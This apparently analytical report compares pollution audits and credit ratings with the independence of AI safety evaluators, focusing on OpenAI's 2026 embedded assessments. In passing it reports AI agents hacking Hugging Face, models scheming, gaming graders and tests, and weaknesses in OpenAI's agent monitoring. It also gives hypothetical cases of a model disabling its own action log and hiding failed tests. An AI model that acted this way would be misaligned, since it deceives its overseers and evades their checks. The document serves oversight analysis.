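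Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left 240 in the old one. Each plant in the new system had to accept an auditor randomly chosen by the researchers, and a central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Staff from engineering colleges then visited unannounced to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks, measuring the same pollutants at the same spot. In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's figures matched these back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

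The researchers also ran back-checks at plants in the old system. For particulates, the fine matter in smoke, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit, including 73% with readings between 75% and 100% of the limit. The back-checks found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in about 29% of readings.

Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but some remained. Auditors still put 39% of particulate readings in the narrow band, compared with 14% in the back-checks. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more truthfully at plants in the new system. The auditors could therefore already measure pollution accurately, and the improvement did not come from better firms joining the scheme.

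The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from J-PAL, the four economists' research network, reports a 28% fall. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants accounted for the improvement, while the share of readings within the legal limit barely moved. This fits the way the regulator punished violations, which gave the dirtiest plants the most to fear from accurate reports. It issued closure warnings or disconnected utilities, its harshest measures, in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

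Duflo and colleagues tested all these changes as one package, so the experiment does not show how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. A flat fee from a central pool would not stop plants from shopping for a lenient auditor if they could still choose who audited them, and higher pay without back-checks would leave auditors free to pocket the money or take bribes. Reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation just as accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had some effect. This comparison over time is weaker evidence than the randomised one, because something else may have changed between the two years. The two-year trial was also too short to show whether auditors and back-checkers would eventually start colluding.

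Gujarat's regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks for the whole scheme in 2012 and put the changes into effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study. J-PAL reports that software now assigns the auditors and the plants still pay, but at a fixed price. A plant can no longer choose its auditor, reward a lenient one or dismiss a strict one. Critics who object to labs' money as such in AI evaluation overlook this difference between paying an inspector and having control over one.

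### How far the comparison holds for AI

The most obvious difference between labs and bond issuers is that there are far fewer labs. The big agencies rate tens of thousands of securities, whereas an AI evaluator may have three or four important clients. S&P was more generous to bonds that were expected to bring it higher fees, which suggests that the temptation grows with the money at stake, so the conflict of interest should be worse in a market with so few buyers.

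There are also few evaluators, which for now makes it harder for labs to shop around. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on dedicated safety evaluation of frontier AI, and many organisations specialise in one kind of risk. A lab that wants a lenient opinion on deception or biological weapons therefore has few places to look. Shopping around will become easier as the field grows, unless the choice of evaluator no longer depends on the lab's preference.

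Another difference is that bond ratings have legal force. Banks and insurers can hold less capital against highly rated bonds, and many funds may buy only investment-grade ones, so a good rating is worth paying for even if investors doubt it. A favourable AI evaluation usually brings no such legal benefit. Under California's law of September 2026, the state will designate qualified verification organisations, but, as Kalkar and colleagues point out, developers do not have to use them. The conflict of interest is therefore milder, because a lab gains less from a false pass, but the evaluator also has less leverage. A plant in Gujarat that skipped its audit risked losing its water and electricity, whereas in most places a lab that finds an evaluator too strict can go without an evaluation. Laws that require audits, such as the one that takes effect in Illinois in 2028, remove that option but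 make a lenient auditor more valuable to labs.

Weak standards of accuracy make this conflict of interest worse. Credit ratings can be checked against defaults, and Gujarat's particulate readings could be compared with a limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Many questions about AI models have neither an agreed limit nor a validated method of measurement. Kalkar and colleagues observe that the criteria and institutions for certifying evaluators do not yet exist either. An evaluator could favour a client by choosing easier tasks, stopping the search early or describing an ambiguous result kindly, all without writing anything false. These choices would be harder to detect than the false readings in Gujarat, which clustered just under the limit. Honest evaluators will also disagree more where methods are poor, and wide disagreement makes it more profitable for companies to shop for a favourable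 evaluator.

Outsiders can check some of an AI evaluator's findings but not others. Errors in bond ratings can take years to show, since agencies first rate many corporate bonds ten or even twenty years before they mature. On the day a chatbot is released, anyone with an account can test a claim that it refuses dangerous requests, so an evaluator's mistake can be exposed sooner than a credit agency's. But nobody outside the lab can repeat a test of an early snapshot or of a system that only the lab's staff use, and no one wants to learn from a catastrophe that an evaluator was wrong about the risk. Gujarat's back-checks worked because a second team could sample the same pipe or chimney days later, but an AI model may have changed by then. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, so a proper back-check would require the lab to preserve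 the version that the first team tested.

The most serious difference is that evaluators need the lab's permission to test an unreleased model. Moody's can rate a company's bonds against its wishes, and plants in the Gujarat experiment had to use the auditors assigned to them. Evaluators of released models are in much the same position as Moody's, but before release they are closer to the agencies that rated mortgage securities, since the lab can prevent a verdict by withholding what they need. The small bias that Jiang and colleagues found is therefore a poor guide to pre-release testing. It comes from corporate bonds, where investors could compare two agencies' ratings and read the borrower's accounts. The 29% rate of false compliance in Gujarat comes from a system in which hardly anyone checked the reports. The difference in checking probably explains the gap, though the two markets differ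 in too many other ways to prove it.

Labs have a reason to want an honest evaluation that bond issuers and polluters mostly lack. If a tester finds a flaw before release, the lab can still fix it, but a company selling a bond gains nothing from hearing that it is a bad risk. A lab has more reason to want a favorable result, as an issuer does, when the evaluator's findings will be published, or when the flaw would be expensive to fix and the launch date is near.

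The labs' present arrangements lack some parts of the Gujarat package. OpenAI's stated policy of paying testers regardless of their results resembles the flat fee in the experiment. But OpenAI still selects the testers, so it can reward a lenient one with the next contract. No independent team routinely repeats a sample of the testers' work.

Selling advice to a company can also compromise an auditor's judgement of it. After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted what else auditors could sell to the companies whose accounts they check. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* says these restrictions seem to be working so far. It finds credit rating agencies more worrying, because selling other services can give them a further reason to please clients. In 2015, Moody's took in $2.3 billion from ratings and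 $1.2 billion from other services. An evaluator that also helps a lab train safer models, as Irregular does, faces the same problem.

### Does reputation keep inspectors honest?

Defenders of issuer-pays argue that an agency should care more about its reputation than about any single client, because a rating that nobody trusts is worthless to the issuer too. Becker and Milbourn quote a report that S&P claimed in June 2007 that "reputation is more important than revenues". They also cite Covitz and Harrison, who found that concern for reputation outweighed the conflict of interest in ratings from 1997 to 2002, before Fitch had become a large competitor.

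Events after 2007 weakened this argument. Mortgage securities with top ratings collapsed, and so did the agencies' reputations. Yet in December 2012 S&P, Moody's and Fitch still accounted for 96% of all ratings, according to SEC figures reported in Inside Mortgage Finance's *S&P, Moody’s and Fitch Dominate Ratings Market* (2012). Many investors needed a recognised rating whatever they thought of the raters, and they had few other agencies to turn to. A scandal can destroy an inspector, as it did Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, but that threat had not stopped Andersen from approving Enron's accounts.

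An inspector can also benefit from a reputation for leniency. Duflo and colleagues point out that auditors under Gujarat's old system had reason to seek one, because the plants hired them. They also mention some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more there, so the market did not value leniency alone. Becker and Milbourn add a point that matters for any young industry. An inspector protects its reputation for the sake of future profits, so if it expects a boom to be brief, it has more to gain from pleasing clients during the boom.

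AI evaluators may risk more by being lenient than Gujarat's auditors did. Their field is small, specialists read one another's reports, and a lab that wants credibility benefits from a strict evaluator, as Anthropic's return to Apollo suggests. The pressure to be strict weakens when the report stays private or the lab needs only a signature. It also depends on readers being able to recognise a lenient report. Gujarat's regulator had suspected for years that its audits were unreliable, but only a second set of samples showed which readings were false.

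## OpenAI's embedded assessments of 2026: what the contracts let evaluators publish

In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations send staff to work inside the company. In an embedded assessment, outsiders study a lab's internal models, records and, to varying degrees, people. Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will each examine a different part of OpenAI's safety work, while Goodfire will mainly serve OpenAI's researchers. Apollo and Transluce have publicly described many of their terms, so readers can trace what would happen to a damaging finding before the report is published.

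### From a promise to signed agreements

Interest in embedded evaluators grew after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. In the opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026) complain that OpenAI disclosed its part only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. Apollo Research argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

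Anthropic pledged to bring in embedded evaluators with employee-level access. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called "employee-like access" for independent evaluators a great idea. Mowshowitz and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) treat his comment as a promise that OpenAI would give such access too.

OpenAI was more cautious in its next document, a set of principles for outside assessors published on 22 September and summarised in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Assessors would examine the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments that it is managing the risks of an activity adequately. They would check whether the evidence is sound, whether staff kept to the stated conditions, and whether training rewards deception. Labs would have time to fix problems before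 publication and could request redactions.

About two weeks after Altman's promise, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. One of its four commitments was to partner with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", according to Koch. When OpenAI announced the four agreements on 16 November, it presented them as meeting the accord. Mowshowitz points out that it did not mention Altman's promise. The accord is much easier to satisfy than the promise, since a lab can have an outside evaluator without giving it anything like an employee's access.

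### Scope, length and payment

The three evaluators assess different subjects. The table draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the parts of OpenAI's announcement that Mowshowitz quotes.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment and controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including any that its tests and monitors missed | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating |
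| Announced access | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems and some researchers | Saved versions of the model from that run, records of its behaviour, and monitoring records | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with selected tests and safety case documents |
| Payment | Probably a market fee, under its usual policy | None, under its usual policy | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs |

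Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. It can also reward cheating that nobody noticed, so METR wants records from the run itself. METR can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI has also agreed in principle to a second METR assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

Apollo is sending six people for four months, whereas the outside testers OpenAI described in its survey answers got three weeks at most. Apollo plans one report on whether training gives models reasons to subvert control, and another on evaluations, internal use and whether anyone could detect the subversion.

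Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, so its staff will be working over Christmas and the New Year. It calls the exercise a pilot. Transluce and OpenAI both intend to follow it with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. OpenAI will provide devices and a temporary workspace.

If Apollo and METR follow their usual policies, only Apollo is charging OpenAI a fee. Transluce has declined payment for itself and its staff for this pilot, which removes one reason to please OpenAI. But Transluce still has an incentive to please OpenAI, because it hopes to have broader access in 2027, which only OpenAI can grant.

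### Access to people and a route for complaints

OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team before the pilot begins, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are ordinary precautions for people who will see unreleased models, but they also allow OpenAI to reject a particular evaluator. A lab could object to a known critic on grounds of confidentiality, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the objection was sincere.

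OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provides for disclosure of conflicts and "cool off periods". In other fields, a cooling-off period stops someone who has evaluated a company from immediately taking a job there. Such a rule would address Bak-Coleman's worry about job offers to evaluators. How well it works would depend on how long it lasts and whom it covers.

Access to employees matters because they often know which records are worth looking at. Apollo may talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to NPR. An employee who has not been approved would therefore be unable to report a problem to Apollo without OpenAI's knowledge. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not yet approved.

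As a further condition, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI officially confirms the information in a formal attestation or Apollo establishes it independently. The rule has a reasonable purpose, since an engineer may misremember something or know only part of the story, and a report should not present a casual remark as the company's position. But it also gives OpenAI control over its staff's evidence, which is often the only evidence of why a team made a decision. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

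Transluce can formally complain about access or redactions, first to its contact at OpenAI and then to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If those steps fail, it can approach the committee directly. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish a record of what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how the refusals affected its work. Publishing this record should discourage unreasonable refusals.

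### What OpenAI can keep out of a report

Transluce has editorial control over its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI receives the text before publication and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce warns that these removals could prevent it from sharing all the evidence for its claims. Transluce is also not allowed to publish results about internal-only models, though it will have access to at least one. The Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings.

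The ban on results from internal-only models is the stricter of these limits. A redaction removes part of a discussion and can leave the conclusion intact, but the ban excludes all findings from these models, however Transluce words them. It also covers the models that outsiders cannot otherwise study, where the public most needs embedded evaluators.

Apollo negotiated a limit on OpenAI's reasons for redaction. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable", according to Apollo's announcement, quoted by Mowshowitz. This protects Apollo from the crudest interference, but it is less useful when an unfavourable finding is also confidential, as most findings about unreleased models will be. OpenAI could then give a plausible confidentiality reason for removing a finding that embarrassed it.

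Apollo and Transluce can both explain how the restrictions affected their conclusions. Apollo calls these "meta-transparency" rights and regards them as essential to the pilot. They are a clear improvement on the contract language that OpenAI published in 2025, which treated even the contract's terms as confidential. An evaluator bound by that language could have had trouble telling readers why its report lacked detail.

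METR followed a different procedure in its earlier work with several labs for the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and much non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public facts it could disclose, which limited the evidence it could cite for its judgement in the public report. METR designed the exercise to recur at intervals, independent of model releases, to avoid the pressure of an approaching launch.

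### One invented finding under the three procedures

Suppose an evaluator reads 2,000 records of an unreleased OpenAI model taking one of the company's alignment tests. In 40 of them, or 2%, the model switches off a log of its own actions. The test catches 10 of these cases and marks the other 30 as good behaviour. A model already on sale does the same in 4 of 2,000 records, or 0.2%. An engineer also tells the evaluator that the team had known about the faulty test for a month.

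The first obstacle is scope, because if OpenAI decides the records fall outside the assignment, the evaluator never sees them and has nothing to redact. If the evaluator does find the problem, OpenAI gets time to repair the test before publication. This delay is sensible, since publishing a live weakness could help someone exploit it, but the public will probably learn about the fault and its repair at the same time.

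Apollo would want to write that the model disabled a log and that OpenAI's test missed three quarters of the cases. OpenAI could ask it to remove the transcripts, the test design and perhaps the exact figures. OpenAI could not demand that Apollo remove the conclusion just because it looked bad, though it might argue that an unreleased model's behaviour is itself confidential. Apollo would include the engineer's remark only if OpenAI attested to it or Apollo confirmed it elsewhere, such as in a dated bug report. Readers would probably see a general criticism without some of its evidence, and a statement that OpenAI had declined to confirm something relevant.

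Transluce could not publish the 2% figure while the model remained internal. In its public report, it would give the released model's rate, which is a tenth as high, and state that the restrictions had affected its conclusions. A careful reader would suspect that something was missing, but could not tell whether it was a minor detail or a rate ten times the published one. The board committee would see both figures. OpenAI decides when to release the model, and if it did so before Transluce published, the ban might no longer apply, because Transluce describes it as covering internal-only models.

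Under the procedure METR used in the spring, OpenAI would first read the finding in a private report and then decide which non-public facts METR could publish. METR could still publish its overall view of the risk. Readers might learn that METR considered OpenAI's testing inadequate but not that the test had missed 30 of 40 cases, so they would have to rely more on METR's reputation.

The public's impression of how serious a problem is therefore depends as much on the type of restriction as on the evaluator's honesty. Apollo, Transluce and METR could each write a complete and accurate account of the same problem, and the public could still get three quite different impressions of it.

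### How far this falls short of "employee-like access"

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Messages written at the time can show what people knew and when, which is hard to reconstruct from approved interviews.

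Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to retract quietly. He distinguished auditors with an employee's access from contractors hired to do a specific job. Mowshowitz praised OpenAI's choice of evaluators for the pilot and welcomed the voluntary work, but he agreed that it did not meet Altman's commitment.

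OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations had no standards yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said they were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models that its researchers use. A company has good reasons not to show outsiders every message on their first day, and the pilot gives evaluators far more than they usually get. But the access is still not employee-like, which is the standard Altman set.

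The disagreement sharpened in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training" (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). If so, Apollo could not answer most of the four questions it had announced, which also cover evaluations, internal use and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind subversion. Nightingale wrote in a memo that Apollo had less access than OpenAI had announced, and not enough to assess the claims it was supposed to.

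Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called Meinke's statement a "mischaracterization" of the initial access OpenAI had intended to give. He said the company was disappointed by what he called an attempt to influence a decision while discussions continued. The disagreement may partly be about timing. But OpenAI's announcement had promised the longer list of materials for the "first stage" of Apollo's work, so a reader could reasonably have expected Apollo to receive them from the start.

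EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo had earlier said the pilot's terms did not meet its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo went ahead anyway. It may have judged that limited access was better than none, or that working inside the company would help it negotiate for more. Both reasons are sensible, but an evaluator that accepts a weak agreement also lets a lab announce a partnership before settling what the evaluator may see.

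This power over scope matters more than the power to redact. Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI removed a paragraph, but it cannot describe a problem in records it never received. OpenAI has used outside checks as an argument against government oversight, according to Faisal, so the public quarrel also hurts the company. Apollo's main recourse for now is publicity, since the Illinois audit law does not take effect until 2028, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

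### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Two days after Brockman signed the accord, OpenAI fired Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Koch and co-authors write that OpenAI reportedly dismissed the three for allegedly sharing information with evaluators. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack, a role that involved talking to them.

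The three dispute the accusation and say they did not believe their dealings with outsiders had exceeded their job mandates. Wang says that an error by OpenAI's IT staff had left an executive's email available, and that Wang opened it by accident and reported it within minutes. Balesni recalls being told that OpenAI had lost trust because of too much contact with outside safety organisations. Balesni had worked with OpenAI's executives and board on an agreement between companies to keep AI reasoning understandable to people.

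The public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI has given few details, perhaps for legal reasons, and the former employees have an interest in defending themselves. Koch and the co-authors support AI whistleblowers, so they are not neutral either. A company is entitled to dismiss people who leak its secrets, though an employee can break a confidentiality rule with good intentions.

Whatever the truth, the dismissals could make the embedded assessments less informative. An employee who speaks to an assessor has to judge what the company will consider authorised. Three colleagues have just lost their jobs in a dispute about that, so many will prefer to say little. The approved list of contacts may help by giving the employees on it some assurance that they are allowed to talk, but employees who are not on it have more reason to stay silent than before.

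### Comparison with AEF-1 and Apollo's own principles

Transluce has promised to document its working conditions in the final report using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard. This will help readers compare the pilot with other assessments, but Transluce could keep the promise even if some of the conditions were poor.

Bak-Coleman's worry about control by a competitor applies more to Goodfire than to these three evaluators, but his point about a lab's power to withhold future access applies to all three. Transluce still has to agree on its 2027 assessment, METR has only a preliminary agreement for its second, and Apollo is arguing about access midway through its first.

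In September 2026, before OpenAI announced the pilot, Apollo Research published *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, which proposes a more demanding test. Evaluators would try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims and report publicly. The paper also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

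The last of these conditions is the least addressed in the terms that Transluce and Apollo have described. Transluce's unredacted report goes to a board committee responsible for safety, which is promising, but Transluce doesn't mention any duty for the committee to act on it or explain why it didn't. If nobody has to act on an evaluator's report, the evaluator is in a weaker position than Gujarat's auditors, who had a regulator's backing, even if the board receives the full report.

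OpenAI is right that there is no settled standard for embedded assessments. AEF-1 and Apollo's principles come from evaluators, who benefit from better access, and OpenAI wrote its own principles with an interest in controlling its secrets. Readers can still compare the pilot against the evaluators' proposals, and Apollo has already concluded that the pilot falls short on access.

### Evidence that evaluators publish unwelcome findings

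Evaluators that depend on the labs have published criticism of them several times. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*, METR complained in 2025 that it had been given little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and reported that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favour. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists its December 2024 finding that several frontier models were capable of scheming when strongly pushed towards a goal. Apollo's later work with OpenAI found that as reinforcement learning progressed, models could increasingly favour what a grader would reward over what users or OpenAI's leaders said they wanted.

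The clearest recent example is METR's review of the system that OpenAI uses to watch its own agents. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) reported finding several previously unknown weaknesses. Rein works for METR and Kaufman for Redwood Research. They spent three weeks on the exercise, had access to OpenAI's internal code, and interviewed about a dozen of its researchers and engineers.

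Their full account, a 61-page internal report, went to OpenAI's researchers and security staff. The public received a blog post on 22 October, ten weeks after the exercise ended. Some delay and abridgement are appropriate for a report on how to get around a security system. The post covered the system only as it stood on or before 21 July and did not assess the changes OpenAI was already making, so this case is weaker evidence of how OpenAI would react to criticism of something it wanted to keep.

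The findings reached a wide audience, and the insurance trade publication Claims Journal covered them in *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). Less than four weeks after the post, OpenAI announced its new agreement with METR and said that it had preliminarily agreed to another assessment of its monitoring. The two sides had probably been negotiating for some time, but OpenAI could still have withdrawn. Its decision to continue is further evidence that a lab will sometimes keep working with a critic, as Anthropic did with Apollo.

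On 5 November METR published a report on Anthropic's use of AI to speed up its model development. NPR writes that the report caused concern about how close the leading companies are to AI that can build more powerful AI by itself, and led to calls for new regulation. But the report is hard to classify as unfavourable, because a finding that a company's product greatly speeds up difficult research is alarming to regulators but may be good publicity with customers and investors.

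Meinke's complaint about access is stronger evidence of independence in one respect, because Apollo made it while still negotiating with OpenAI and, very likely, while OpenAI was paying Apollo. Chen's displeased reply shows that such complaints can strain the relationship. But the complaint also served Apollo's own interest, since its reputation would suffer if it put its name to a superficial assessment. The complaint does not show how Apollo would handle a damaging result about a model after a friendlier negotiation.

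These cases show that dependent evaluators sometimes publish bad news about a lab, but not how often they withhold it. Suppose one evaluator finds six serious problems in a year and publishes all six, while another finds ten and publishes the six that the lab will mind least. Their public records would look equally critical, so counting harsh reports would not reveal that the second evaluator had withheld four problems.

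An evaluator can also censor itself before it has a finding, for instance by leaving a sensitive question out of its proposal because it expects a refusal. The unredacted report that Transluce sends to the board committee would not reveal the omission, since it contains only what Transluce decided to investigate and write.

A few features of the pilot make omissions easier to notice. Apollo announced its four questions before starting and has promised to list those it could not assess, so readers can check whether it answered each one. Transluce will publish its rejected requests. METR and Apollo are both due to study how models misbehave in training. If they examine the same run and only one reports a serious problem, other researchers would know to look into the discrepancy, though it might come from differences in methods or access rather than leniency.

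## Goodfire and Scale AI: what a lab's investment does to a supplier

Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, is a shareholder in Goodfire, the fourth organisation in OpenAI's pilot. OpenAI invited Goodfire's researchers to study the insides of its models even though the investment was public. In June 2025, two months after Anthropic invested, Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI models. Google, Scale's largest customer, began talking to other suppliers that week. Like evaluators, Scale worked for several competing labs at once and learned some of their secrets, though it is not a safety startup.

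### Seed money from the Anthology Fund

Anthropic's connection with Goodfire began with the Anthology Fund, a $100 million fund for AI startups that Anthropic launched in July 2024 with Menlo Ventures, one of its own investors. According to VCPost's *Anthropic, Menlo Launches $100M Fund To Invest in AI Startups* (2024), Menlo supplies the cash and Anthropic gives each startup $25,000 in credits for its Claude models. Credits for 100 startups would total only $2.5 million.

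The startups also meet Anthropic's staff. FinTech Futures' *Menlo Ventures and Anthropic Launch $100M Anthology Fund to Accelerate AI Innovation* lists quarterly sessions on making better use of Claude and a demonstration day twice a year, with Anthropic leaders such as Daniela Amodei among the hosts. A short summary on the video site Dailymotion, *Anthropic and Menlo Ventures Launch $100 Million Anthology Fund*, adds that Anthropic takes no shares in the startups but gets feedback on its products. It compares the fund to one that Apple and the venture firm Kleiner Perkins started in 2008 for iPhone developers. Anthropic presumably wants more products that run on Claude, as Apple wanted more apps for its phone. If so, the fund gives Anthropic influence over these startups mainly as their supplier.

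Anthropic named trust and safety tooling as one of the fund's five main areas. According to Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025), Goodfire received one of the fund's first investments, in a seed round that also included Lightspeed Venture Partners. Goodfire's early team had close ties to the rest of the field. Tom McGrath had co-founded DeepMind's interpretability team, and Lee Sharkey had co-founded Apollo Research. Nick Cammarata had started OpenAI's interpretability team with Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic.

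### Anthropic's $1 million

In April 2025, less than a year after its founding, Goodfire raised a $50 million Series A led by Menlo. Anthropic took part, reportedly with $1 million. Menlo called it Anthropic's first direct investment in another company.

Goodfire was selling access to Ember, a platform for finding and adjusting the parts of a model that produce a behaviour. An API that returns only a model's answers is not enough for this work, so Goodfire needs either an open model, such as DeepSeek's R1, or the developer's cooperation. In *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Goodfire said it would use some of the money for projects with frontier developers.

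Anthropic's contribution was small by any measure:

$1 million ÷ $50 million = 2% of the round

Anthropic's share of the company was much smaller than 2%, because the round bought only part of Goodfire. The announcement gave no valuation, but if the new investors received 20% of the shares, a common figure for a Series A, Anthropic would have got 2% of 20%, or 0.4%. A month earlier, Anthropic had announced that it had raised $3.5 billion, partly for its own interpretability research, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic-Backed Goodfire Raises $50 Million to Access AI’s ‘Internal Thoughts’*. So Anthropic was also a competitor of sorts, with far more money to spend on the same research.

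Anthropic's name helped Goodfire more than its money did. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, praised interpretability in Goodfire's press release, and the Goodfire website advertised "$59M from Menlo, Lightspeed, Anthropic and other leading investors", though Anthropic had supplied less than 2% of that sum. Few customers can judge whether an interpretability method works, so they have reason to take notice when a lab with its own experts invests. Anthropic's gain is less clear. Fast Company Middle East suggests that it may benefit from Goodfire's insights, but Anthropic could read much of the published research without owning shares.

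### The Series B and Anthropic's rights

On 5 February 2026 Goodfire announced another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, in a round led by B Capital. Anthropic is not among the investors named in Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, or in the press release carried in Venture Capital Access Online's *AI Lab Goodfire Raises $150M at $1.25B Valuation* (2026), which lists existing and new investors separately. The press release's list ends with "and others", which could cover a small contribution. But Anthropic most likely did not invest, because Goodfire had publicized Anthropic's support heavily a year earlier and would probably have mentioned a second investment.

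Goodfire and Menlo announced no board seat, veto or other special right for Anthropic. The board seat from the Series A went to Deedy Das, a partner at Menlo. Investors often keep their rights private, so Anthropic may have some, but $1 million would not normally buy much influence. Menlo is the more important link between Goodfire and Anthropic, because it has a director at Goodfire and a financial interest in Anthropic's success. As a director, Das has a legal duty to act in Goodfire's interests, and there is no evidence that he has done otherwise.

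Goodfire was also becoming less dependent on the labs. It listed Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, among its partners. It had identified a new class of markers for detecting Alzheimer's disease by studying the internal workings of a biological model from the company Prima Mente. It had also used interpretability to halve the rate at which one language model invented facts. Goodfire could refuse an offer because it had $150 million in new funding and customers outside the labs.

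### OpenAI's attempt to buy Goodfire

OpenAI approached Goodfire in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to work out how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. A price above $5 billion would have been at least four times Goodfire's February valuation. The two sides discussed a purchase or a partnership, and Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's research, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

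According to the report Mowshowitz relays, Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable otherwise. This could mean that the founders expected the company to sell for a higher price later, that they thought it would do more good if it stayed independent, or both. Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh its public purpose against the highest bid. Staying independent also made commercial sense, since Anthropic and Google DeepMind would probably not have let an OpenAI subsidiary examine their unreleased models.

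Anthropic's shareholding was probably too small to matter in the talks. If it began at 0.4% and the new shares issued in the Series B made up 12% of the company, it would have fallen to about 0.35%. In a sale at $5 billion, Anthropic would have received about $18 million, an excellent return on $1 million but a trivial sum for a company of its size. A stake that small also carries too few votes to block a sale.

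### Goodfire's work inside OpenAI

The November 2026 agreement gave OpenAI some of what it had wanted from the purchase. Goodfire will send interpretability researchers to work inside OpenAI and will use its own platform to analyse OpenAI's models. The work is mainly meant to monitor and debug training runs and to improve alignment, which means making a model's behaviour match what its developers intend. The findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make the models safer. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

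Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work, and the description supports that. A contractor helps a company do its work better, whereas an independent assessor tells outsiders whether the company's claims about itself are true. Apollo, for example, has to publish two reports on questions it announced in advance. OpenAI described no such report for Goodfire and set no public question for it to answer.

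Suppose Goodfire finds a pattern inside an OpenAI model that appears whenever the model hides a failed test from its user. As a contractor, Goodfire would tell OpenAI's researchers, who would change the training until the pattern went away, and everyone involved could regard that as a success. As an assessor, Goodfire would also want to know how often the model had hidden failures, why OpenAI's existing checks had missed them, and whether the new training had stopped the behaviour or only made it harder to detect. The public needs those answers, but the researchers running the project may have little time to look for them.

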